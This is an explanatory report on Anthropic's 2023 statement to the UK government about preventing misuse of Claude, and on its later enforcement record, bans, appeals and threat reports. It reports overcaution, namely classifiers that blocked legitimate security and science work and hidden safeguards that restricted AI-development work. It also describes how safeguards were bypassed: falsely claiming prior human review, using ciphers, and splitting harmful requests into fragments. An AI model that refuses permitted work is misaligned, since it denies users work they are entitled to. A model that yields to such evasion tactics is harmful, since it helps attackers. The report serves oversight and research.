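# Anthropic's 2023 statement to the UK government on preventing misuse of Claude, and the later record

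## What did Anthropic tell the UK government in 2023?

Anthropic is an American AI company that develops Claude, a family of AI models that people use for writing, research and programming. Some people use such models for harmful purposes, such as fraud, hacking or producing abusive material. In October 2023 Anthropic told the UK government in one paragraph how it enforced its rules against such misuse. The paragraph was one of nine answers on safety policy it wrote before the AI Safety Summit, an international meeting the government hosted at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023.

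Anthropic could watch for misuse because it offered Claude as a service. Individuals used Claude through a chat application, and businesses connected their own software to it through an application programming interface (API). Each business identified itself with an API key, a secret code that gave its software access to Claude and let Anthropic charge it for that use. A company that runs its model this way can see how people use it and can ban those who break the rules, which means permanently closing their accounts. The UK Government's *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety* (2023) explains that developers who release a model for anyone to download have much less control.

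### The request

In September 2023, the Technology Secretary, Michelle Donelan, asked the leading AI companies for their safety policies. Anthropic's *Our response to the UK Government's internal AI safety policy enquiries* dates the company's letter to 5 October. Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta published their answers on 27 October. In a press release that day, *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, the UK Government presented the exercise as a way to increase transparency and spread good practice.

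The government sorted the subject into nine areas:

- deciding when it is safe to build more capable systems
- testing models for dangerous abilities
- reporting and sharing information
- securing the models against theft
- receiving reports of vulnerabilities
- identifying AI-generated material
- research on risks
- preventing and monitoring misuse
- controlling training data

Many of the companies had already made commitments in six of these areas in July 2023. The UK Government proposed two more, one of which was misuse monitoring.

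*Emerging Processes*, published alongside the companies' answers, lists detailed practices under each heading. Officials described it as a "potential menu" and stressed that it was not mandatory policy. They showed it to the companies before publication, but Anthropic's letter predates the published version by three weeks. The company may therefore have written its answer without the full list, which affects how harshly the gaps should be judged.

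### The six claims

Anthropic's *Preventing and monitoring model misuse* is about 140 words long. It has six sentences, and each makes one claim:

1. Anthropic employs a team dedicated to enforcing its Acceptable Use Policy, the published rules on what people may not do with its products, and its Terms of Service.
2. It is building "more exhaustive tooling capabilities" and enlarging the team, so as to monitor for harmful and malicious behaviour and act on it.
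3. It tracks metrics on users and customers who violate the policy, with automated actions and reviews that follow from rules and thresholds. It continually refines these.
4. It queues cases for human reviewers, who audit the automated systems and decide edge cases.
5. Its enforcement team regularly audits its classifiers, the automated systems that label a request or an answer as harmful or harmless, to make sure they categorise harmful content appropriately.
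6. It shares information with government authorities or other AI labs if it sees "sufficiently concerning violations occurring on other platforms".

Claims 3 to 5 describe a familiar kind of system, in which software labels content and violations accumulate on an account's record. Once they reach some threshold, the software acts by itself or passes the case to a person. People also check the software's work. The word "queue" suggests that reviewers see a selection of cases in order of priority, as one would expect of any service with many users.

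The value of the audits in claim 5 depends on which exchanges the auditors sampled, which Anthropic did not describe. Reviewers who look only at flagged exchanges will find harmless content that the classifier flagged by mistake, but not harmful content that it missed. To find misses, they have to sample exchanges that the classifier passed as harmless, or learn of the misuse some other way. Anthropic also did not say how often its auditors sampled exchanges or what error rates they found.

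Anthropic's paragraph is almost entirely in the present tense (Anthropic employs, tracks, queues, audits and shares). It describes practice as of October 2023 and contains few promises. Claim 2 is about the future, but it gives no date, headcount or budget, and it mentions effective monitoring only as the purpose of the expansion. If Anthropic had stopped auditing its classifiers a year later, the description would have been out of date, but Anthropic would not have broken any explicit commitment in the text. The paragraph is also limited as evidence. A letter to a government is a considered statement, and a company has reason not to put falsehoods in one, but Anthropic included nothing in the paragraph that would let an outsider check whether the system worked.

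### "Violations occurring on other platforms"

Only claim 6 is about telling anyone outside the company, and it is oddly worded. Taken literally, it covers misuse that Anthropic notices on other companies' services. For example, if Anthropic's staff saw criminals using a rival's chatbot to write phishing messages, they would tell the rival or the authorities. On this reading, Anthropic made no commitment about disclosing misuse of Claude on its own service, the misuse it was best placed to see.

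Anthropic may have meant the wording literally. The UK Government wanted companies to understand how people misused other groups' models as well as their own, and gave phishing with a competitor's model as its example of a useful warning sign.

The other possible reading is that "violations" means violations of Anthropic's own Acceptable Use Policy, since Anthropic used "violate" in that sense earlier in the paragraph. That policy applies only to people who use Anthropic's tools and services, so a violation on another platform would be misuse of Claude with effects elsewhere, such as a network of fake social media accounts posting text that Claude wrote. On this reading, claim 6 is about Claude, but it is still narrow. On either reading, it doesn't cover someone who asked Claude for help with a weapon and posted nothing anywhere.

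Anthropic may have drafted the sentence badly and meant that it would share information about any serious violation, but that reading requires ignoring the last four words. The rest of the sentence is also loosely worded, because Anthropic alone decides what is "sufficiently concerning", and "government authorities or other labs" leaves it free to tell one and not the other.

Anthropic made one firmer commitment in its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023), where it undertook to report content that exploits or abuses minors to "relevant authorities and organizations where appropriate". This covers Claude's own users, but only for one category of harm.

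### The rules that the team enforced

The version of the policy in force when Anthropic wrote its letter took effect on 15 September 2023. Anthropic arranged the prohibited uses in seven groups:

- abusive or fraudulent content, including spam, scams, malware and unauthorised access to computer systems
- child sexual exploitation or abuse
- deceptive content, including disinformation campaigns, fake reviews and passing off Claude's output as a human's
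- illegal or highly regulated goods and services, including weapons and drugs
- psychologically or emotionally harmful content, such as encouragement of self-harm
- sexually explicit content
- violent, hateful or threatening content

The document forbids academic plagiarism and betting on sports as well as help with explosives. A "violation" in the sense of claim 3 could therefore be anything from a trivial breach to a grave crime, so a count of violations would mean little without a breakdown by type.

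Businesses also could not use Claude for political campaigning or lobbying, covert tracking of individuals, social scoring, or decisions on parole and sentencing. They could not let it decide automatically who qualified for credit, a job or housing. Anthropic barred law enforcement uses too, except for US agencies doing back-office work or analysing data to locate missing people. A business that used Claude in giving consumers legal, medical or financial advice had to have a qualified professional review the content first, and had to disclose that it used Anthropic's services. Any business that offered the public a Claude chatbot had to tell people that they were talking to an AI system.

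The policy listed three sanctions for breaches: Anthropic "may" issue a warning that asks for a change in behaviour, adjust the safety settings of the user's product, or suspend access. It did not match sanctions to offences or mention permanent bans by name. Anthropic later revised both the policy and the sanctions. The paragraph sent to the government is even vaguer, referring to "appropriate action" and "automated actions" without naming a sanction.

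### Set against the government's list

The table compares the main practices that the UK Government listed under the misuse heading with what Anthropic wrote under the same heading.

| Practice on the government's list | Anthropic's paragraph |
|---|---|
| Understand misuse of one's own and other groups' models | Monitoring of users and customers (claims 2 and 3); other platforms in claim 6 |
| Report broad patterns, such as the rate of filtered inputs or the number of banned users | Metrics tracked internally (claim 3); no mention of publication |
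| Decide how long to keep usage logs | Nothing |
| Filter inputs and outputs | Classifiers (claim 5); no mention of whether they block content |
| Train or instruct the model to avoid harmful answers | Nothing |
| Restrict suspicious users, through warnings, rate limits or bans | Unspecified "automated actions" (claim 3) |
| Explain restrictions and let users appeal | Nothing |
| Check customers' identities, more strictly where the risk is higher | Nothing |
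| Set protocols for telling authorities about users | Claim 6, with the limits discussed above |
| Prepare to roll back or withdraw a model | Nothing |
| Assess safeguards regularly, with both automated and human review | Claims 4 and 5 |

Anthropic's answer is strongest on the last row. Officials recommended combining automated and human review because automated checks can miss intricate cases, while human checks are hard to scale and can intrude on privacy. Anthropic described such a combination, but it gave no numbers, thresholds or response times, and did not indicate that users could appeal or that results would be made public. Some secrecy is defensible, since abusers could use a published threshold to stay just below it. That does not justify withholding the number of accounts banned in a year or whether an appeals process exists.

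Anthropic's statement did not specify which logs the company kept or for how long, so readers cannot tell how far back its reviewers could look. The government warned in its paper that investigators of a severe case might need logs from several months earlier, but that long retention could also damage privacy.

A blank in the table does not prove that Anthropic lacked the practice, because the company spread its answers over nine pages. Its work on training Claude to refuse harmful requests, for instance, fits equally well under other headings. The paragraph is almost entirely about detection and enforcement, despite the word "preventing" in its title.

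Other companies' answers were not much fuller. OpenAI (2023) described proactive investigation, monitoring and the vetting of incoming reports, but it also gave no figures and said less than Anthropic about how automated and human review fit together. Microsoft gave one figure, saying that its Azure OpenAI service stored prompts and generated content for up to 30 days to detect abuse, unless a customer had been approved to turn the monitoring off.

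### Assessments in 2023 and 2024

Within days of publication, Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues scored the six companies in a rapid review for the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a research centre in Cambridge. Fifteen researchers checked each company against the 42 practices in the government's paper, giving two points for meeting a practice, one for maybe meeting it and none for failing to meet it. Anthropic came first with 82%, or about 69 of 84 points. Google DeepMind and Microsoft each scored 75%, OpenAI 74%, Amazon 58% and Meta 48%.

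That 82% covers all nine answers, and only six of the 42 practices concerned misuse. Anthropic did particularly well on capability scaling, where it was the only company that had already published a policy. It lost most of its points on training data, where it seems to have thought the question was only about user data. Two of the reviewers' general findings are more relevant to misuse. No company met the practice of preparing for worst-case misuse, including by withdrawing a model quickly, and none did particularly well on sharing information with government authorities. The reviewers graded what companies had written, so a weak system described clearly could outscore a strong one described badly.

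The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) gave a harsher verdict on 31 October 2023 in *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses*. MIRI wanted an indefinite halt to progress towards smarter-than-human AI and judged the policies by that standard. Nate Soares skimmed them and found none close to adequate, but ranked Anthropic's first, slightly ahead of OpenAI's. Matthew Gray read them more closely and thought the two about equal. Soares called misuse monitoring reasonable and "nice to have", but doubted it would do much against existential risks.

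Gray argued that unless a company says something plainly wrong, its written policies leave little to evaluate, so a meaningful judgement has to draw on its track record. One of Gray's examples came from Google DeepMind's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023). In discussing monitoring after release, the company reported that over a million people had used its database of protein structures. Gray objected that this figure measured the benefits of a model and did not show whether anyone was misusing it.

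Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, compared the policies of 30 developers and sorted their prohibitions into 127 categories. Anthropic's policy explicitly covered 69, the most of any developer. Among developers of closed models, Cohere and OpenAI came next, with 46 each. Klyman cautioned against treating the count as a measure of a policy's strength, because every policy also contained a catch-all ban on illegal content.

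Klyman found little to compare on enforcement. Of 14 developers covered by an earlier transparency study, 10 had disclosed high-level details of how they enforced their policies, eight had disclosed whether users could appeal, and seven had disclosed whether they gave users a justification when they acted. Social media companies, by contrast, regularly published reports on their enforcement. Klyman saw little indication that AI developers would share quantitative data, and pointed out that a company that does not invest in enforcement loses nothing by publishing a long list of prohibitions. Anthropic had told the UK government that it was investing in enforcement, but its October 2023 paragraph gave no figures for the size or results of that investment.

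## Who enforces the rules on using Claude, and with what tools?

The enforcement team that Anthropic described to the UK government in 2023 is now called Safeguards. Anthropic still called it Trust and Safety in June 2024. *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes a team of specialists in policy, enforcement, product, data science, threat intelligence and engineering. They write the usage rules, advise the staff who train Claude, test new models before release and investigate misuse. This supports claim 1, that a dedicated team existed, but only partly supports claim 2, that Anthropic was enlarging the team and improving its tools. The team clearly has more tools now, and Anthropic was still recruiting for it in August 2025, but the company gave no headcount or budget.

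### How the rules changed

Anthropic renamed its Acceptable Use Policy the Usage Policy in 2024. In *Updates to our Acceptable Use Policy (now “Usage Policy”)*, it said it had given more detail on who the rules covered and set extra requirements for high-risk uses.

The written sanctions became harsher. In 2023 Anthropic listed warnings, changes to safety settings and suspension. In its *Usage Policy* (2024), in force from 6 June, it said it might "throttle, suspend, or terminate" access (throttling means slowing it). ConductAtlas' *Safeguards Team Monitoring and Enforcement* quotes a clause, added later, in which Anthropic said it might also block or modify Claude's outputs.

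Anthropic has since lowered its threshold for imposing sanctions. It could previously impose them if it learned that a user had violated the policy, but the *Usage Policy* that took effect on 12 November 2026 lets it do so "if we suspect that you may have violated" the rules. A classifier's label can only justify suspicion, so the new wording may describe what Anthropic already did. However, it gives wrongly banned users weaker grounds for contesting the ban.

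The list of prohibited uses changed as Claude became able to act as an agent, carrying out long tasks through other software. In its *Usage policy update* (2025), Anthropic added a section on attacks against computers and networks. It also loosened some rules, replacing its ban on all lobbying and campaign content with a narrower one on deception, disruption of elections and the targeting of voters, and limiting the high-risk requirements to services for consumers.

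Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) combined its rules on fake accounts and fabricated news sites into one section on deceptive campaigns. The company had seen state media outlets, propaganda offices and commercial firms use Claude to run such networks. Users also may not disguise the origin of content and plant it in sources that search engines and AI systems use for answers. Where Claude controls dangerous machinery, a qualified person must be able to stop it, and the equipment must enforce its own limits, such as those on speed and force. Anthropic also prohibited sustained, needless cruelty towards its models. It relaxed some other rules. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*, reported that Anthropic had ended its blanket ban on personalised vote targeting by campaigns and removed journalism from its high-risk list.

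### The path of a request

Claude's training is the first barrier. Safeguards staff work with the training teams on what Claude should decline, and Claude learns to recognise attempts to write malicious code or plan a fraud. Users can sometimes get round these refusals with a jailbreak, a prompt designed to make a model ignore its safeguards.

Classifiers run during conversations. Most are versions of Claude that Anthropic has prompted or retrained to detect one type of violation, and several can run at once. Anthropic also checks uploaded images with hash matching, which compares a digital fingerprint of each image with those of known child abuse material.

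If a classifier detects likely spam or malware, the system can add instructions to Claude's prompt that steer its answer, and the user may not notice. In a narrow set of cases, the system stops Claude from answering. In June 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5 had hidden safeguards restricting work on developing advanced language models, and that Anthropic would make them visible. A spokesperson said "We made the wrong tradeoff" and apologised.

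Some misuse is apparent only across many exchanges. A single political comment looks harmless, for example, but an account that produces thousands of them under different names may belong to an influence operation. Anthropic therefore uses software to summarise individual interactions and then analyse the summaries together for signs of misuse. Human investigators look for the most serious cases by comparing unusual spikes in activity with normal use, checking outside reports and watching hacker forums.

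The last step is action on the account, from a warning to a permanent ban. Anthropic says on its help page about warnings and appeals that warnings to API customers depend on thresholds of violating behaviour across the whole account. This closely matches the "rules and thresholds" in claim 3, though Anthropic has not made the thresholds public. Claim 4, on human review, is harder to check because Anthropic says it combines automated systems with human review but doesn't say which decisions people make.

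### Blocked cyber requests

The 2023 statement left open whether classifiers blocked anything. They now block many requests about hacking, before Claude can answer. For Fable 5, Anthropic trained them to sort cybersecurity requests into four categories:

- prohibited uses, such as ransomware, other malware and sabotage of power or water systems, which they should always block
- high-risk dual uses, such as penetration testing (authorised break-ins to find weaknesses), which they should block until Anthropic has better ways to establish who is asking
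- low-risk dual uses, such as scanning publicly accessible systems, where they allow many requests but still block a large fraction
- benign uses, such as analysing logs or fixing known flaws, which they should allow

Anthropic deliberately blocks some harmless requests so that fewer dangerous ones get through. It calls this a "safety margin" and made it larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models.

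Anthropic's safeguards can block legitimate users. Helton (2026), in *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, described being blocked in April 2026 after asking Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, about new configuration options in a common programming tool. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that once something in a conversation had triggered the safeguards, even simple follow-up messages could fail, so security researchers had to start again.

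The problem extends beyond security work. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes independent tests in which Fable 5's safeguards interfered with the results. The model's accuracy on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 93% to 56%. Anthropic later said that the next version, Fable 5.1, produced fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, but that its safeguards were still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's. The Usage Policy now says that a block is not in itself evidence of a violation.

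Security workers can apply for looser blocking through a scheme that Anthropic launched in April 2026. Since October, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) has had three tiers:

| Tier | Typical work | Who can apply | Maximum users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis | Individuals and organisations | No default limit for organisations |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits | Organisations | 75 |
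| Specialized Access | Testing critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 |

Individuals have to show a government photo ID. Red teams need evidence such as a professional accreditation or a redacted test report. Anthropic reviews every top-tier application with the US government. Participants must let Anthropic retain their data unless their organisation has an exemption. Anthropic still prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks and election interference in every tier.

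In 2023, UK officials recommended this kind of identity check, which is stricter where the risk is higher, but Anthropic's statement omitted it. Anthropic still trusts organisations to attest to their own security controls.

### Bans and appeals

Anthropic (2025) has published ban figures for each half-year since July 2024 in the Transparency Hub on its website. The latest edition of *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) covers the first half of 2026. The shares in the table are calculated from Anthropic's rounded figures.

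| Half-year | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals upheld | Child abuse reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% | 421 |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% | 613 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% | 5,005 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% | 15,079 |

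Bans rose almost eightfold between the last two periods. Anthropic did not explain the rise or break the bans down by reason. More customers, more fake accounts, stricter enforcement or better detection could each account for part of it. Anthropic may also have changed which bans it counts. In August 2025 it mentioned only violations of the Usage Policy as grounds for action, but in January 2026 it added breaches of its terms of service and of its rules on supported countries. The count may therefore include people who signed up from an unsupported country as well as people who wrote ransomware.

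By the 2026 figure, Anthropic banned about 63,000 accounts a day. Reviewing each one for five minutes would take about 650 people working eight hours every day, so most of the bans were presumably automatic.

The child abuse figures cover what Anthropic reported to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US clearing house for such material. They are also not consistent over time, because Anthropic counted pieces of content until the end of 2025 and reports after that, and it added classifiers that can find images missing from the databases of known material. The classifiers explain little of the increase. Hash matching, which compares images with those databases, produced 12,614 of the 15,079 reports in early 2026, while the classifiers produced 2,018. Another 193 reports concerned other matters such as grooming. These categories add up to 254 fewer than Anthropic's total,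 and Anthropic did not explain the difference.

About one appeal in ten succeeded in the first half of 2026, but mistakes were probably less common among bans in general than among appealed bans. Only about 3.5% of banned users appealed, and they were probably unlike the rest. An ordinary customer who needs Claude for work has much more reason to contest a ban than a spammer who loses a thousand automatically created accounts.

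Overturned bans equal 0.37% of all bans. The share of bans that were mistaken is probably higher, since some wrongly banned people never appeal and Anthropic, which judges its own decisions, may reject good appeals. Anthropic might also restore some correctly banned accounts out of leniency. Estimating the true share would require reviewing a random sample of bans, including uncontested ones.

The rise in successful appeals is still concerning. Overturned bans increased about 25-fold while bans increased eightfold. Anthropic may have become more generous in deciding appeals, or different people may have appealed, but the same pattern would also appear if wider automatic enforcement had caught more innocent users.

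Individual complaints are consistent with that picture but do not prove it. By mid-2026, reporters had described a company that lost all access to Claude and a developer whose suspension Anthropic reversed after it drew public attention. Anthropic generally directs people in this position to its appeal form. On the same help page, it warned that replies were taking longer than normal and blamed a recent launch and a growing volume of email.

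### The study of 832 accounts

Ban totals don't show what the banned users were doing. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, by three Anthropic researchers (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), gives much more detail about cyber misuse. The researchers analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned between March 2025 and March 2026. They chose accounts whose activity they knew well enough to match against MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques. They extracted a total of 13,873 actions from summaries of each account's activity.

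They then scored each user's risk from 0 to 100 by adding three components: the threat the person posed, how much Claude contributed to the harm requested, and the actual or potential impact. Traditional risk formulas multiply such factors, so a zero on any one makes the whole score zero. With addition, a person who had built working malware but had no known victim would still get a substantial score. A high score therefore indicates worrying misuse but does not predict that an attack would succeed.

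The share of users with medium or higher risk rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. About 80% had misused Claude Code, but their risk scores were no higher than those of people who used the chat application or the API. The riskiest users differed in what they asked for. The 54 who had Claude help them move between machines inside a network had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group.

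Guru and colleagues found that 560 of the 832 users in their sample, or 67%, had used Claude to develop malware. Press claims about "67% of banned accounts" misread this finding. Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025 alone, for many reasons, and the researchers did not draw their sample at random. Even among people banned for cyber misuse, the sample probably over-represents those who left a detailed trail. The 80% figure for Claude Code has the same limitation.

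Better detection may also explain part of the rise in risk, as Guru and colleagues acknowledge. If investigators became better at spotting serious intrusions, the average score would go up even if attackers behaved as before. The researchers point out that requests also shifted towards work inside networks, such as an 8.9% increase in searches for user accounts. That is some evidence of a real change, but better detection could have produced it too. Guru and colleagues also conclude that the number of attackers using AI is growing, but they can't infer this from percentages within a chosen sample.

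### Outside checks on the classifiers

The best outside evidence on the classifiers comes from two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), Anthropic described their work and said it gave testers early versions of its classifiers, copies of Claude without protection and direct access to the classifiers' scores.

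The testers found serious flaws. They could bypass detection entirely by falsely claiming in a prompt that a human had already reviewed the content. They also got harmful requests through by writing them in cipher or splitting them into innocent-looking fragments. Anthropic said it patched the first weakness and improved its detection of disguised requests. It also redesigned the safeguards' architecture because one jailbreak worked so broadly. This is Anthropic's own account, but a company has little reason to invent flaws in its own safeguards.

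Anthropic said when it re-released Fable 5 in 2026 that CAISI had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This is weaker evidence because it is Anthropic's own summary of a favourable verdict. Anthropic also runs bug bounty programmes, which invite outsiders to report weaknesses in its classifiers.

Anthropic gives the government access voluntarily and can withhold it. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* says that in September 2026 Anthropic left AISI out of testing before the release of Claude Mythos 5.1. The Cabinet Office replied that AISI continued to work closely with Anthropic. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, neither side said the relationship was over.

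These tests measure whether a skilled attacker can defeat the classifiers, while the audits in claim 5 concern whether the classifiers label everyday traffic correctly. In August 2026 Anthropic discussed false alarms and misses when explaining how it had refined Fable 5's biology classifier, but that account covered only the development of one tool. Anthropic also has to report on its content moderation under the EU's Digital Services Act. Its report for May to December 2025 covers only parts of Claude.ai, its chat service, and so leaves out the API. Anthropic does not appear to have published a regular audit of the kind it described in 2023, with the number of exchanges its staff sampled and the share of harmful ones that the classifiers missed.

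## How was misuse found, and what was missed?

Without a published audit of the classifiers, the main evidence on whether Anthropic's monitoring has worked is its threat reports, which describe cases that its investigators found and stopped. It has published four:

- Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025), released on 23 April although its title is dated March, with four cases
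- Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), from August, with ten cases
- Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), from November, about a single operation
- Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), from September 2026, about activity that Anthropic stopped between December 2025 and August 2026

The first came out more than 18 months after Anthropic's October 2023 letter to the UK government. Until then, the public had very few case histories with which to judge the monitoring the company had described. Anthropic was catching some people during that time. On 22 October 2024, its automated checks banned two of four accounts that a North Korean hacking group had just created, and the group abandoned the other two without sending Claude any prompts. Anthropic did not describe this case until August 2025.

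In its first report, Anthropic called its investigators' work a "safety net" for harms that its routine detection had missed. So the classifiers did not stop many of the published cases, at least at first. Anthropic could not confirm that three of the report's four schemes had succeeded, which involved a tool for breaking into security cameras, a recruitment scam and a novice's malware. The fourth, a commercial influence operation, used Claude to run more than 100 fake social media accounts that interacted with tens of thousands of real ones.

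### Data extortion, 2025

In the main case in the August 2025 report, a criminal used Claude Code to steal organisations' data and demand money for keeping it private. Anthropic labelled the attacker GTG-2002 (GTG stands for Generative Threat Group). Claude scanned thousands of remote-access systems for weaknesses, collected passwords, helped the attacker move through victims' networks and wrote disguised malware. It then sorted the stolen files, used the victims' financial records to decide how much to demand, and wrote the ransom notes. The demands started at $75,000 in Bitcoin and occasionally exceeded $500,000, with deadlines of two or three days.

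Before Anthropic stopped the operation, the attacker had stolen patient records, bank details, social security numbers and restricted defence documents. Anthropic wrote that the campaign had potentially affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions. In its shorter summary, Anthropic (2025) wrote that the attacker had "targeted" at least 17, so the number of successful break-ins is unclear. Neither version gives the number of victims who paid.

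Anthropic mentioned only in passing, in its account of another case, how it found the attacker. It credited "ad hoc threat hunting", meaning investigators looked for suspicious activity without waiting for a routine alert. After finding the attacker, Anthropic banned the accounts, began building a classifier for this kind of attack, added another detection method and shared technical details with authorities and partners. The need for a new classifier suggests the existing ones did not cover such attacks well.

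Among the other cases in the August report, threat hunting also exposed a Chinese group that had used Claude during a nine-month campaign against Vietnamese telecommunications companies and government databases. Clio, a tool that analyses conversations in bulk while protecting users' privacy, led Anthropic to a Russian-speaking malware developer. Samples of the developer's malware appeared on a public scanning site within two hours of Claude writing the code. Press coverage and information from partners exposed North Koreans who were using Claude to hold remote jobs under false identities. An independent researcher alerted Anthropic to a romance-scam bot with over 10,000 monthly users.

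For four of the ten cases, Anthropic did not explain how it found the activity. The entry for one of these cases, a service selling synthetic identities, mostly repeats the text of another entry, about a shop for stolen credit cards.

### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a spying operation by GTG-1002, which it judged with high confidence to be a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group chose about 30 targets, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Its software then gave tasks to several copies of Claude Code, which mapped networks, found weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tested stolen passwords and sorted stolen data by intelligence value.

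Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a weakness, then preparing and carrying out an attack, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the break-in. Claude also made mistakes that hindered the attackers, sometimes claiming to have passwords that did not work or presenting public information as a secret discovery.

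The attackers deceived Claude about the purpose of the work and escaped notice for long enough to launch the campaign. Anthropic said the attack was eventually detected because it was sustained. By then the attackers had broken into a handful of their targets, extracted data, and apparently handed lasting access to other teams. Anthropic did not say when the attack began, so readers cannot work out how long it went undetected.

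Over the next ten days Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with authorities. It also improved its cyber classifiers and started work on systems to detect autonomous attacks earlier. The bans ended the attackers' access to Claude but could not remove them from networks they had already entered.

Some security researchers doubted the account. Three days after publication, the security blog mbgsec (2025) complained that Anthropic had released no code, recordings of network traffic or indicators of compromise (traces, such as internet addresses, that defenders can look for in their own records). Outsiders therefore could not investigate for themselves. The blog also asked why Chinese attackers who wanted to stay hidden would use Claude when they had plenty of Chinese models available.

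The complaint about missing data is strong. Anthropic said it had shared information with affected organisations, but the public still had to take its word about the attack, and Anthropic did not set out its evidence that the Chinese state was responsible. In September 2026, it published indicators for many of its new cases, which outsiders can check.

The question about motive is weaker, because attackers may accept some risk of exposure to use a more capable model. Anthropic's later cases include several Chinese security bodies and contractors that used Claude for routine work, although this evidence also comes from Anthropic.

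Anthropic also corrected its announcement of the campaign a day after publishing it. The announcement had said that Claude made thousands of requests per second, but Claude actually made thousands of requests in total at the peak, often several per second. This was a serious error in a figure that Anthropic used to show how little people were involved. However, several requests per second is still too fast for a human hacker, so the correction does not undermine the conclusion that software ran most of the attack.

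### Surveillance by Chinese security bodies

"Stability maintenance" is the Chinese authorities' term for suppressing unrest and dissent. In 2026 Anthropic banned a cluster of accounts, which it labelled GTG-14021, that people linked to local police and state security bodies in China were using for this purpose. There were three operations:

- A city's cyber police unit used Claude Code to monitor public opinion, query a government surveillance database and write daily reports on politically sensitive incidents. It also tracked a prominent dissident account run from abroad.
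- A user linked to a police academy had Claude write guidance that named ten private citizens for "control". This included stopping them from petitioning the government, summoning them for coercive interviews and monitoring their movements.
- A local state security bureau produced daily briefings on dissidents and human rights groups overseas. It asked for the route of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver and details of Uyghur cultural venues in Turkey, and wrote a manual so that colleagues could use Claude in the same way.

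Two of these operations were already part of an office's daily work when Anthropic stopped them. Anthropic did not say whether the authorities had acted against any of the ten citizens. It also did not say how it found the accounts, a significant omission given that its safeguards had failed.

Anthropic admitted that its safeguards "did not perform uniformly". Claude refused one request for a weekly stability maintenance report, but produced the guidance naming the ten citizens when the user tried again. In another operation, Claude complied over many sessions and nothing stopped it. After banning the accounts, Anthropic began mapping related activity, tracking the users' digital signatures and using the findings to train Claude and develop new safeguards.

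### How the influence operations came to light

Anthropic was more open about detection in the September 2026 report's section on influence operations, which are covert attempts to manipulate public opinion. It described nine operations, gave a source for each, and rated most of them on the Breakout Scale, which runs from one (content confined to a single community on one platform) to six (the widest impact).

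| Operation | How Anthropic found it | Reach |
|---|---|---|
| Russian propaganda through a radio station in the Central African Republic | Tip from INPACT/All Eyes on Wagner | 4 |
| Fake news sites run by a French advertising agency | Own investigations | 2 |
| Election manipulation platform aimed at Malaysia | Own detections | 2 |
| Content for Russian state media | Own detections | Not rated |
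| Iranian state propaganda bodies | Own investigations | 3 |
| Fake news for rural Bangladesh | Own investigations | 3 |
| Network linked to an Iranian opposition group in exile | Own investigations | 2 |
| Pro-government posts in Kenya | Tip from OpenAI | 1 |
| Campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood, linked to the United Arab Emirates | Own investigations | 3 |

Anthropic therefore credited seven of the nine to its own work and two to outsiders. One of the outside tips, from a group that investigates the Russian mercenary company Wagner, exposed the operation with the highest reach rating, which was putting content on the radio every day. "Own investigations" is a vague label, since an investigator may start from a press article or a partner's warning.

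Anthropic argued that it can catch such operations early because it sees people planning and writing material before they post it. Most of the content it found had attracted little or no genuine engagement, but this could reflect weak propaganda as well as early detection. In at least one case, Anthropic was clearly late. A former editor at a Russian state outlet used Claude while spreading false claims about Moldova's president before the election of 28 September 2025. The report covers only activity that Anthropic stopped from December onwards, so the ban came at least two months after the vote.

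### Harmful requests that got through

Anthropic reported that one Iranian actor, GTG-30006, used free accounts to build spyware and phishing pages aimed at people inside Iran. Claude refused nine out of ten of the actor's openly malicious requests, but the safeguards were less consistent when the actor split the work into smaller pieces. The actor still built a program that recorded keystrokes and took screenshots. The refusal figure covers only this actor's openly malicious requests, so it is not a general success rate.

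Two other Iranian units, which used 16 accounts between them, got similar results. Claude refused their explicit requests for profiling and propaganda, but the safeguards let through many requests for software for their surveillance.

A group in northern Yemen used Claude Code to develop guidance software for rockets and missiles. The safeguards blocked many of its requests but not all. The group test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and returned to Claude within hours to find out what had gone wrong. Anthropic found the group through an internal investigation, banned its accounts and shared information with governments and companies. Anthropic had no evidence that the group had deployed a working weapon, but the group had already built simulation software that it could run without Claude.

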